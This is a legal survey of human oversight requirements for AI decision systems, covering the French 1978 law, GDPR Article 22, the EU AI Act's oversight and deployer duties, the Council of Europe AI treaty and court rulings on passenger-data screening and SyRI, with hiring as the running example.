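# Human oversight requirements in AI law and their basis in human rights

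## What human oversight rules are and which laws they come from

Human oversight rules are legal requirements that a person be able to monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system and to correct, override or stop it. Legislators have written them mostly for systems whose output can lead to someone being denied a job, a loan, a benefit or their liberty. Some rules give a right to the person affected, while others put duties on the company that builds the system or the organisation that uses it. The oldest dates from 1978, and the best known today is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

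A job applicant might send a CV to a large employer, have it scored by a screening system, and be rejected after a recruiter sees the score. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, which carry the Act's strictest duties. The page also uses hiring to illustrate why AI is hard to police. Often nobody can find out why a system produced a particular output, so it is difficult to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone.

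The law can require human oversight at three points in this example. When the system is designed, a rule can require the developer to show recruiters how reliable a score is, or to build in a limit beyond which the software must hand the case to a person. When the decision is made, a rule can require a recruiter to consider the CV before a rejection goes out. If the applicant then complains, a rule can require someone with the power to change the result to review it.

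All three were under discussion before the AI Act existed. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces them to a 2020 Commission policy paper, which listed operating limits set at the design stage, human validation before an output takes effect, human review afterwards, and live monitoring with the power to intervene or switch the system off. These measures help different people. A design rule slightly improves the odds for every applicant but may do nothing for a particular person who is rejected. A right to review can reverse that person's rejection, but only if they suspect that something went wrong and complain.

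### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when they must act before each decision takes effect, and *on the loop* when they watch, and can intervene in, a system that acts by itself. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the human in the loop to a gate that must open before anything passes, and the human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process that would run without it. They illustrate the difference with an older engineering scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and goes ahead if they don't. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role has changed in kind, because the suggestion no longer needs their approval.

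The recruiter is in the loop if the employer's software holds every rejection until the recruiter clicks "confirm". The recruiter is on the loop if the software sends the day's rejections at midnight, except any the recruiter pulls from the queue. Baum and Laux count even a routine sign-off as a gate if the process cannot finish without it, so a recruiter who clicks "confirm" four hundred times in an afternoon without opening a CV is still in the loop.

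These phrases describe a person's position but not whether the person in it does any good. For that, lawyers need a stricter idea, *meaningful human involvement*, which is involvement by someone with the information, authority and time to reach a different result. A *solely automated decision* is one made without any human involvement that the law counts as real. An *override* occurs when the recruiter departs from the score. The main threat to overrides is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

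Someone who reads the system's logs every Friday is also on the loop in Baum and Laux's scheme, but is too late to help an applicant rejected on Tuesday and can only change how the system treats later candidates. A complaint that reopens one applicant's case does not fit the scheme well, because Baum and Laux consider only people's involvement while a system is running, but several laws provide for this kind of review.

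*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader definition of human oversight, developed by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law who met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

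The word "deliberate" excludes a recruiter who happens to notice an odd score. The employer has to assign the task to someone, train that person and give the role a place in the organisation. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the hiring case, real-time oversight would be the recruiter correcting one applicant's score. Systemic oversight would be a developer studying thousands of scores and retraining the model, and compliance oversight would be an officer who reads the complaints and orders the retraining. The layers matter particularly for discrimination, because a recruiter looking at one CV cannot see that the software scores women lower on average, and it takes someone like an analyst with a month of scores to notice.

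This definition covers only preventing harm. It leaves out applicants who want a person to consider their case, whatever the outcome. Some of the laws below protect something closer to that wish, which is one reason people who support "human oversight" can want different rules.

### The bodies of law involved

Human rights treaties and constitutions mainly bind states. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a person can bring a case against a government but not against a company. An applicant turned down by a ministry could invoke such rights directly, but against a private employer they apply mostly indirectly, through the legislation that states pass to protect those rights. The Convention dates from 1950 and has no provision on automated decisions, so any argument that it gives a right to a human decision-maker has to rest on its broader provisions.

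Human oversight rules could rest on many rights. The Commission's 2020 paper named human dignity, non-discrimination, private life, data protection, an effective remedy, a fair trial, free expression and free assembly among the rights that AI might affect. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, asks whether such a long list leaves out any human right. Also, showing that a system can affect a right does not show that the right entitles anyone to a human reviewer.

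Anti-discrimination law binds both private and public employers. It prohibits *direct discrimination* (disparate treatment in the United States), which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. It also prohibits *indirect discrimination* (disparate impact in the United States), where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a screening system that marks down employment gaps applies the same rule to everyone but tends to hurt women who left work to raise children, so the employer has to justify the rule.

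This is *general law*, meaning it applies whatever technology the employer uses. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, explained in guidance that employers who use algorithmic hiring software may violate their existing duties under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Those duties come from the statute, so they do not depend on the guidance. But anti-discrimination law does not generally require a human at any of the three points. An employer may let software choose, provided the choice does not discriminate. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies reach decisions, is also general law.

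Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Most of it is also general, so the employer needs a lawful basis for handling the CV whether the details go into a spreadsheet or a neural network. But Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies specifically to automation. It restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, argue that the GDPR, though formally an ordinary regulation, carries core constitutional principles into a society run partly by algorithms. On that reading, Article 22 helps apply values first addressed to states to a private employer.

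*AI-specific law* consists of duties that apply when an AI or automated decision system is used. The leading example, the AI Act, divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This duty is more like product safety law than a right of the applicant.

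Baum and Laux point out that lawyers often conflate the two European rules. Many read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human on the loop who is prepared and able to step in. An employer could satisfy one rule and fail the other. For example, a recruiter who reads each CV and then writes every rejection personally avoids the GDPR problem, but may be unable to notice that the scoring system's scores have drifted.

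### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

The idea of requiring human oversight by law began in France, after a news report in the 1970s revealed that the government planned to connect the data it held on citizens through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The report caused a scandal, and the data protection law that followed went further than early German statutes, which, as Djeffal notes, had no rule on automated decisions. The French government's 1976 draft included such a rule for courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private bodies.

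The final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), and the law took effect the following year. Article 2 covered decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Courts could not base such decisions on an automated personality profile at all, while administrations and private bodies could use one, but not as the sole basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them. A French employer in 1978 could therefore consult a computed profile of an applicant but could not reject the applicant on that alone. According to Lanna's *France* (2026), the same law contained the first standards for algorithms in the public sector.

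French legislators had few such systems to examine. They were reacting to "crime coefficients" in the United States and to a future they disliked. The parliamentary report that Djeffal cites conceded that human decisions are fallible, but it expressed fear that decisions would lose their "humane character" and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

For some years, only France had the rule. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, omitted it. The European Commission then included a close copy in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, and Article 15 of the final Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to adopt a version. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, traces today's GDPR rule through the same history. Article 15 was weaker than the French rule. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000)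 describes it as a qualified right. Its exceptions were broad, allowing automated decisions in connection with a contract or where a statute authorised them, subject to safeguards such as a chance for people to put their point of view.

While the directive was being drafted in 1992, the Commission worried that human decision-makers might give too much weight to a computer's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". This problem, known as automation bias, can affect a recruiter who sees the score. Yet the directive, on its face, covered only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, where there may be no recruiter at all.

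The European Parliament tried to close that gap when the EU replaced the directive. Its 2014 text for the GDPR would have barred significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated profiling and required a human assessment with an explanation. The word "predominantly" would have covered many recruiters, but negotiators dropped it, and the GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, kept "solely". The GDPR added a right to obtain human intervention in some cases where automated decisions are lawful. It also loosened the law in places. Lanna observes that it allowed national legislators to authorise automated decisions that French law had previously forbidden. In 2018 the Council of Europe added its own rule when it modernised Convention 108, giving people a right to have their views considered before a significant, solely automated decision.

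The AI Act has a different origin. According to Griesel and Matschak, an expert group that advised the Commission treated oversight as one safeguard among several and thought that more intensive testing could make up for less oversight. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. For AI in employment, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. So in December 2026, the GDPR and anti-discrimination law apply to the system that scored the applicant, but the EU's most detailed oversight rule does not yet apply.

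People who study these rules disagree about what should follow, and most take one of four positions. Some hold that human rights law already requires a human decision-maker wherever a decision seriously affects someone's life. Supporters of AI-specific law say existing law leaves gaps, and that filling them requires duties written for AI that bind providers and deployers before anyone is harmed. Defenders of general law reply that equality, data protection and administrative law already cover cases such as a rejected application, and that legislators should strengthen and enforce those laws instead of regulating a technology. Sceptics doubt that human review works, because reviewers often miss a system's errors and a badly designed check can produce what Gaube and colleagues call an "illusion of human control".

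## The case that human rights law requires a human decision-maker

No general human rights treaty expressly gives people a right to have a human decide their case. The European Convention on Human Rights, the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights all lack such a provision. The modernised Convention 108, a data protection treaty, comes closest, but it entitles people only to have their views considered, not to have a person decide.

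People who believe in a right to a human decision-maker derive it from broader rights. They argue that a treaty guarantees something, such as a fair hearing, and that only a human can provide it. Lawyers can usually establish the guarantee from the treaty's text. But whether only a human can provide it is often a factual question about what machines and reviewers can do, which lawyers can't settle by reading the treaty.

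### From five rights to a human reviewer

Most versions of the argument start from one of these rights:

| Right | European Convention | International Covenant | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private life | Article 8 | Article 17 | Articles 7 and 8 |
| Fair hearing | Article 6 | Article 14 | Article 47 |
| Effective remedy | Article 13 | Article 2(3) | Article 47 |
| Equality | Article 14 and Protocol No. 12 | Articles 2 and 26 | Articles 20 and 21 |
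| Dignity | Preamble to Protocol No. 13 | Preamble | Article 1 |

The argument from private life depends on proportionality. A state that searches through someone's personal data interferes with their private life, and it may do so only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts therefore ask what safeguards limit the harm from a system's mistakes, and one such safeguard is a person who checks the output. The need for this check depends on the system. Software that marks someone as a possible terrorist would need a human reviewer, but software that schedules bin collections hardly would.

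The case for requiring a human decision-maker is strongest in court. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, interprets the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as a right of access to a human judge, and the right to choose one's lawyer as a right to a human lawyer. She is an independent expert whose reports carry weight but do not bind states. Her report relies on Article 14 of the Covenant and on the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant and treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute. Judges must decide without improper influence or pressure, put aside personal bias, and appear impartial to a reasonable observer.

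Those standards do not obviously exclude a machine, since it has no career to protect and cannot be bribed. The greater risk comes from whoever builds it. Satterthwaite reports the UN Secretary-General's concern that governments, and even private companies, could influence judgments through how they design and train a system. An opaque system could also leave a litigant with nothing to contest, because nobody can explain how it reached the result.

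Having a human judge does not automatically solve this problem. If there is a right to a human judge, that judge has to actually decide the case. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has called automation bias one of the greatest threats from AI in the justice system. It fears that judges would justify departing from the software instead of explaining their decisions. Judges might also face reprisals for departing from it. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines.

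This right also has limited reach, because employers, banks and benefits offices are not tribunals. The European Court of Human Rights has long let an administrative authority decide first, provided that a court with full jurisdiction can then examine the case afresh. A benefits office could therefore automate a refusal without breaching Article 6 as long as the claimant can take it to a judge, though the judge might not hear the case until months after the payments stop.

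The right to an effective remedy leads to a similar result. The *Explanatory Report* (2024), the Council of Europe's commentary on its new AI treaty, describes the established test. A remedy must be able to put the situation right directly, and the person must have enough procedural protection to make real use of it. So someone must have the power to undo the decision, and the person complaining must know enough to challenge it. This suggests that a human should hear the complaint, since a system that made a mistake may well repeat it when asked to check. But it gives no reason why a human should have made the original decision.

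Equality provisions prohibit discrimination whether a person or a machine is responsible for it. Article 26 of the Covenant guarantees equal protection of the law in general, while Article 14 of the European Convention applies only in combination with another Convention right, a gap that Protocol No. 12 fills for states that have ratified it. None of these provisions prescribes a way of making decisions. A human reviewer might notice that a system treats a group worse, but the Council of Europe lists automation bias among the ways that discrimination gets into AI-assisted decisions. Reviewers can therefore contribute to discrimination themselves, so whether equality law favours having one depends on evidence about how they behave.

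Dignity is the only ground on which a human decision could be valuable regardless of its result. The Council of Europe explains that AI should not dehumanise people or "reduce them to mere data points", and that dignity requires acknowledging the complexity of human identity and experience. A rejected job applicant could reasonably say that a score does not acknowledge that complexity. The legal basis for this argument is thin, though. The Covenant's general reference to dignity is in its preamble, which helps to interpret the rights that follow but does not add one. The Charter's guarantee of dignity in Article 1 is binding, but the EU's highest court did not rely on it when it insisted on human review of airline passengers. Whether dignity gives people a moral claim to a human decision is a separate dispute.

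### The passenger-data cases

The Court of Justice of the European Union has examined the private-life argument in detail in two cases about airline data. One, *Opinion 1/15* (2017), concerned a draft agreement to send passenger name records, which are airlines' booking details, from the EU to Canada. Canadian authorities would have analysed the records automatically to help with security checks. The Court held that such analyses necessarily produce some errors because they apply pre-set models and criteria to unverified data. It also held that the extent of the intrusion on private life depends mainly on those models and criteria and on the databases used. The criteria therefore had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.

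Five years later the Court applied this reasoning to the EU's own scheme. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive. It argued that the law covered every passenger without any ground for suspicion, that the method of pre-screening was unclear, and that five years was too long to keep the data. It also objected that Belgium had extended the scheme to travel within the EU, which in its view indirectly brought back internal border control. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions, including whether the directive itself respected the Charter, and the Court of Justice of the European Union answered them in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), case C-817/19.

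Under the directive, airlines send their records to a passenger information unit in each country. Software compares the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or tests them against criteria set in advance. If it produces a match, an officer must review that passenger individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes anything to the police or other authorities. Those authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger solely on the automated processing.

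The reason for the review was largely practical. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the software was wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified. Given this error rate, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the scheme's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. Without it, the authorities would spend most of their time on innocent people, who would be under suspicion because of how they had booked a flight.

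The figure is also some evidence that reviewers can be useful, because they found the errors. It does not show how many of the remaining passengers were also innocent. This review also could not catch a dangerous passenger whom the software missed, since officers review only the matches.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires member states to lay down clear and precise rules for the officers' review. Each unit needs objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must also let officers check whether the automated processing discriminated. An officer must not forward a match that gives no reasonable suspicion or that the officer has reason to believe is discriminatory. Authorities that receive a match must take the officer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated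 result. The unit must keep records of both the review and the automated processing, and must have enough staff and equipment to carry out the review.

Without such criteria, two officers could treat the same facts differently, and one could introduce a prejudice that the software did not have. The Court therefore wanted a uniform practice within each unit.

The directive forbids basing the software's criteria on characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or health. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as covering indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion can also be unlawful. An officer with one passenger's file, like a recruiter with one CV, is badly placed to notice a disadvantage to a whole group. The judgment partly addresses this problem by relying on a data protection officer and a national supervisory authority to monitor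 the processing. Both can examine the criteria and databases.

In the best-known passage, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their assessment process, their criteria or the weight of those criteria without human intervention or review. The Court added that such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. The officer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger, unable to show that the result was discriminatory, might also lose the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees.

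Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, describes the exact scope of the ban as debatable but notes that the Court clearly insists on a meaningful human role. The wording fits a model that keeps adjusting itself while in use better than one that engineers train once, freeze and submit for approval. The Court's concern about opacity would apply to both, since a frozen model can be just as hard to understand.

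A passenger who suffers an adverse decision must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

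This judgment is the best authority for a human reviewer under European human rights law, but it does not establish a general right to one. The directive already required the review, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to the units' work. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the review in holding that the advance screening could be compatible with the Charter, so it did not have to decide whether the Charter would require human review if legislators had left it out. Its reasoning suggests that the Charter would require it for a scheme as intrusive and as often wrong as this one, but leaves open what the Charter would require of a scheme that was wrong one time in a thousand.

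The passengers also got less than the phrase "human decision-maker" suggests. An officer works from a file without hearing from them, and a passenger whom the officer clears has no obvious way of learning that the software had picked them out. The officer checks the system for the passengers' benefit, but this would not satisfy someone who wanted a person to listen to them.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

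A Dutch court had already ruled against an automated system under the right to private life, apparently on different grounds. The Dutch government used the system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), to detect fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the legislation governing SyRI did not comply with Article 8 of the Convention.

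Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary by a civil liberties group, reports that SyRI interfered disproportionately with private life because it was not transparent and controllable. It also mentions a substantial risk that people in so-called problem neighbourhoods, where the government used the system, would be discriminated against and stigmatised on the basis of their ethnicity and their social and economic status. The summary does not mention the lack of a human decision-maker, so it does not support reading the ruling as one against automated judgments of people.

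Adding a human decision-maker would not have met these objections. An official who could not find out why SyRI had flagged a household could not have tested the result. The passenger-data scheme was defensible partly because officers had criteria for checking matches. Both cases suggest that transparency matters more than the presence of a person, since a reviewer who cannot understand the system adds little. However, the Hague judgment has limited weight because it came from a single national court of first instance.

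### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

States recently decided against including a right to human review in a human rights treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), the organisation of 46 states behind the European Convention, opened the treaty, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, for signature in September 2024. Four of its articles are relevant to human oversight.

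Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. Oversight here includes audits, regulators and certification. The Council of Europe explains that states "are encouraged" to include human oversight among these mechanisms. Article 10 requires measures to ensure that AI respects equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing law defines them. It also commits states to measures for overcoming inequalities.

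Article 14 requires that people get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and that they have an effective way to complain to the authorities. Where a system significantly affects someone's enjoyment of human rights, Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". Under the same article, states should seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. An applicant whose rights were at stake could use these articles to demand information and a way to complain, but neither article requires a person to take or review the decision.

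The Council of Europe goes further in its commentary on Article 15, explaining that effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", either before or after the decision, by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Amoroso (2025) concludes in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that this does not create a duty. The drafters stated that their commentary was not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Lawyers can use it to make sense of vague wording like Article 15's, but "should" indicates a preferred method rather than an obligation.

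Earlier drafts did contain an obligation. Amoroso traces it from a 2021 policy paper, which called for a mandatory right to human review in the public sector, to the first draft of June 2022. That draft included a right to human review of decisions that AI systems took or substantially informed, and the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human. By July 2023 the safeguards no longer included the right to review. By December the option of dealing with a human had also been dropped, and only a bracketed mention of the importance of human review remained. The final text omits that mention too. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly both pressed for human review in the spring of 2024, without success.

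The drafting group met behind closed doors, so the reasons for the weaker text are uncertain. According to press reports that Amoroso cites, the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and critics saw the weaker text as a concession to get countries outside Europe to sign.

This history counts against the view that human rights law already contains the right. In 2020 the committee preparing the treaty listed sufficient human control and oversight among principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee, which is why it wanted a new rule. But the history is not conclusive, because diplomats may give up a clause to win a signature without accepting that existing law lacks the right. Article 21 of the treaty also preserves whatever rights people already have under other agreements.

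The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force. That ratification was the EU's, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The official record contradicts some web pages that report the treaty as already in force.

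The treaty's effect on private companies will vary by state even once it applies. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's main rules and taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's coverage of public and private users to the setting in which states negotiated it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the rules to private companies and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will rely on the AI Act.

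### Whether states must require a human anyway

Amoroso nevertheless argues that human rights law does require human oversight, and that the missing clause makes no difference. The argument relies on the doctrine of positive obligations, under which states must protect people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently required states to adopt effective rules that minimise foreseeable risks to those rights. It developed this doctrine mainly for dangerous industries and environmental hazards.

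On this view, an AI system that makes or substantially informs decisions about people is another foreseeable risk. Amoroso accepts that humans make mistakes, often bad ones, but thinks they make different mistakes from machines. AI systems detect statistical patterns without understanding what the data mean or how a decision will affect someone. A person can therefore catch errors that the system cannot recognise, and technical safeguards such as self-checking AI cannot yet do this in a person's place. If human oversight reduces the risk and nothing else can replace it, states have a duty to require it.

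This argument is better than a direct appeal to the treaty texts, partly because it can cover private employers. A job applicant cannot bring a case against a company in Strasbourg, but can complain that the state failed to regulate the company. The argument still extends the doctrine by analogy, and Amoroso cites no Strasbourg judgment that applies the doctrine to an automated decision. A court might also find the differences between a chemical plant and a scoring system important. For example, a thousand unfair rejections may go unnoticed in a way that an explosion would not.

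The argument also depends on factual claims that could prove false. Amoroso asserts that a human involved in the decision can prevent or reduce the harm from AI errors in most cases. But he also warns that time pressure, deference to superiors and punishment for mistakes can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. To avoid this, he says, reviewers need real power to approve or override, training in how the particular system fails, an interface that helps them intervene, and an employer that rewards them for scrutiny. If those conditions are necessary, a law that merely put a person in the loop would not fulfil the duty he describes.

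Amoroso's claim that humans are irreplaceable is also limited in time. He makes it about the present and the foreseeable future, and AI is changing quickly. If a second, independent system caught more wrongful rejections than a recruiter did, the duty to minimise risk would favour the second system. Anyone who still wanted a recruiter would need a different argument, probably one based on dignity.

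The general law of treaties poses a further difficulty. The Council of Europe describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights treaties as an obligation of result, which leaves states free to choose the means. A state could reply to Amoroso that it had chosen rigorous testing, independent audits and a quick appeal to a court, and that these protected people as well as a human decision-maker would. To win, the applicant would have to show that they did not. In the recommendations that Satterthwaite cites, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights similarly left the means open, calling for bans on AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law and a halt to high-risk ones until "adequate safeguards are in place", without specifying that those safeguards must include a human.

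Most of these sources require protection against arbitrary, unexplained or discriminatory decisions, and treat a human reviewer as one way to provide it. The main exception is Satterthwaite's reading of the right to a tribunal, in which the right itself includes a human decision-maker. Elsewhere, the case for a human is strongest when a system is often wrong, the consequences are serious, and nothing else can check an individual result before it does harm. The passenger-data scheme met all of these conditions. A system that scores CVs might meet them too, but to show this, a rejected applicant would first need to find out how often it was wrong, and very few can.

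## The case for oversight rules written for AI

Supporters of AI-specific law start from the difficulty of challenging a scoring system. A rejected applicant has to know that the system exists, suspect that it was wrong, and find out how it treated other people. A prejudiced manager may leave witnesses or a careless email, but an applicant marked down by software gets the same polite rejection as everyone else. A law that relies on complaints will therefore leave much of the harm unaddressed.

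Supporters also argue that the company that built the software is best placed to prevent mistakes, because it knows what data it used and where the scores are unreliable. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to cover the system's accuracy for specific groups and its foreseeable harms. An employer could discover the same facts only by running its own tests, and an applicant could hardly discover them at all. If three hundred employers use the product, one correction by the provider protects all their applicants, while a successful lawsuit may change the practice of only one employer.

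Court remedies can also come too late. A court can award money to a job applicant two years after a rejection, but by then someone else has the job. Money is an even poorer remedy in health care. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of a smart insulin pump with a faulty sensor. The system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. A duty that applies before anyone uses the pump could prevent that injury.

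These arguments justify safety duties in general more clearly than they justify human oversight. Legislators could respond to all of them by requiring tests, documents and warnings, without involving a recruiter. Supporters of oversight must also assume that testing will miss some errors and that a person can catch some of them while the system is running. A 2021 Commission plan that Griesel and Matschak describe went further for policing, migration and asylum. It held that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in those areas and that a human should always make the final decision. The AI Act has no such general rule, and its Article 14 requires only that people be able to step in.

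### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article's five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments to the Act. Paragraph 1 sets out the provider's basic duty to design a system, including its interface, that people can effectively oversee.

"Effectively" is the most demanding word in the article. It suggests that an override button is not enough if recruiters cannot tell when to press it. An inspector can easily confirm that the button exists, but not that recruiters would press it at the right moments. For this reason, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats effective oversight as a key example of a duty that traditional compliance testing struggles to address.

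Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that phrase includes departures from the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. A company that sells its scores as an aid to reading CVs should therefore expect some busy recruiters to reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs.

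Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the CV software to pass applications in a language it handles badly to a recruiter without scoring them. Or the provider could instruct employers to have a second recruiter read one in every twenty rejected CVs. Nearly all of the second option's considerable cost falls on the employer.

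Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, so that a recruiter knows, for instance, whether a score of 70 predicts job performance or only similarity to past hires
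- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system, or stop it in a safe state, which in hiring might mean that no queued rejections go out after someone presses "stop"

A recruiter must have these abilities, but Article 14 does not require the recruiter to use them on any particular CV, so an employer could comply even if nobody read most of the applications. This fits Baum and Laux's reading of the article as a rule about humans on the loop.

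Paragraph 5 is stricter and is the only part of Article 14 that requires humans in the loop. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

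The word "separately" matters because it affects how many errors a second reviewer catches. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in ten and they judge independently, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict, or if the same blurry photograph misleads them both, the figure could stay close to one in ten.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match here can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption applies where mistakes may do the most harm. Even then, Article 26, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event.

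### What the employer owes the applicant

Most of Article 26 concerns the deployer's everyday use of a system. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trainee who needs a manager's permission to change a score would probably not qualify. The employer may still organise its own staff, and the Act does not limit how many CVs one person may handle.

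The employer must also check that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must report a serious incident immediately. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against women by a scoring system could count as a serious incident, as could an injury caused by a machine.

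Two disclosure duties address invisible harm. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Anyone who uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, so an applicant would at least know that software had played a part.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect and what specific harms those groups face. It must also describe the human oversight measures and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

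This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links public services to areas such as education, health care, social services and housing. A ministry would therefore have to assess its CV-screening software, and a private hospital might have to. A supermarket chain would not, even if it rejected far more people.

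Member states may be able to extend the duty. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and lets national authorities scrutinise systems more rigorously, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. Article 2(11) also permits national laws that are more favourable to workers whose employers use AI, but it is less clear that this would help job applicants.

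According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring software. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

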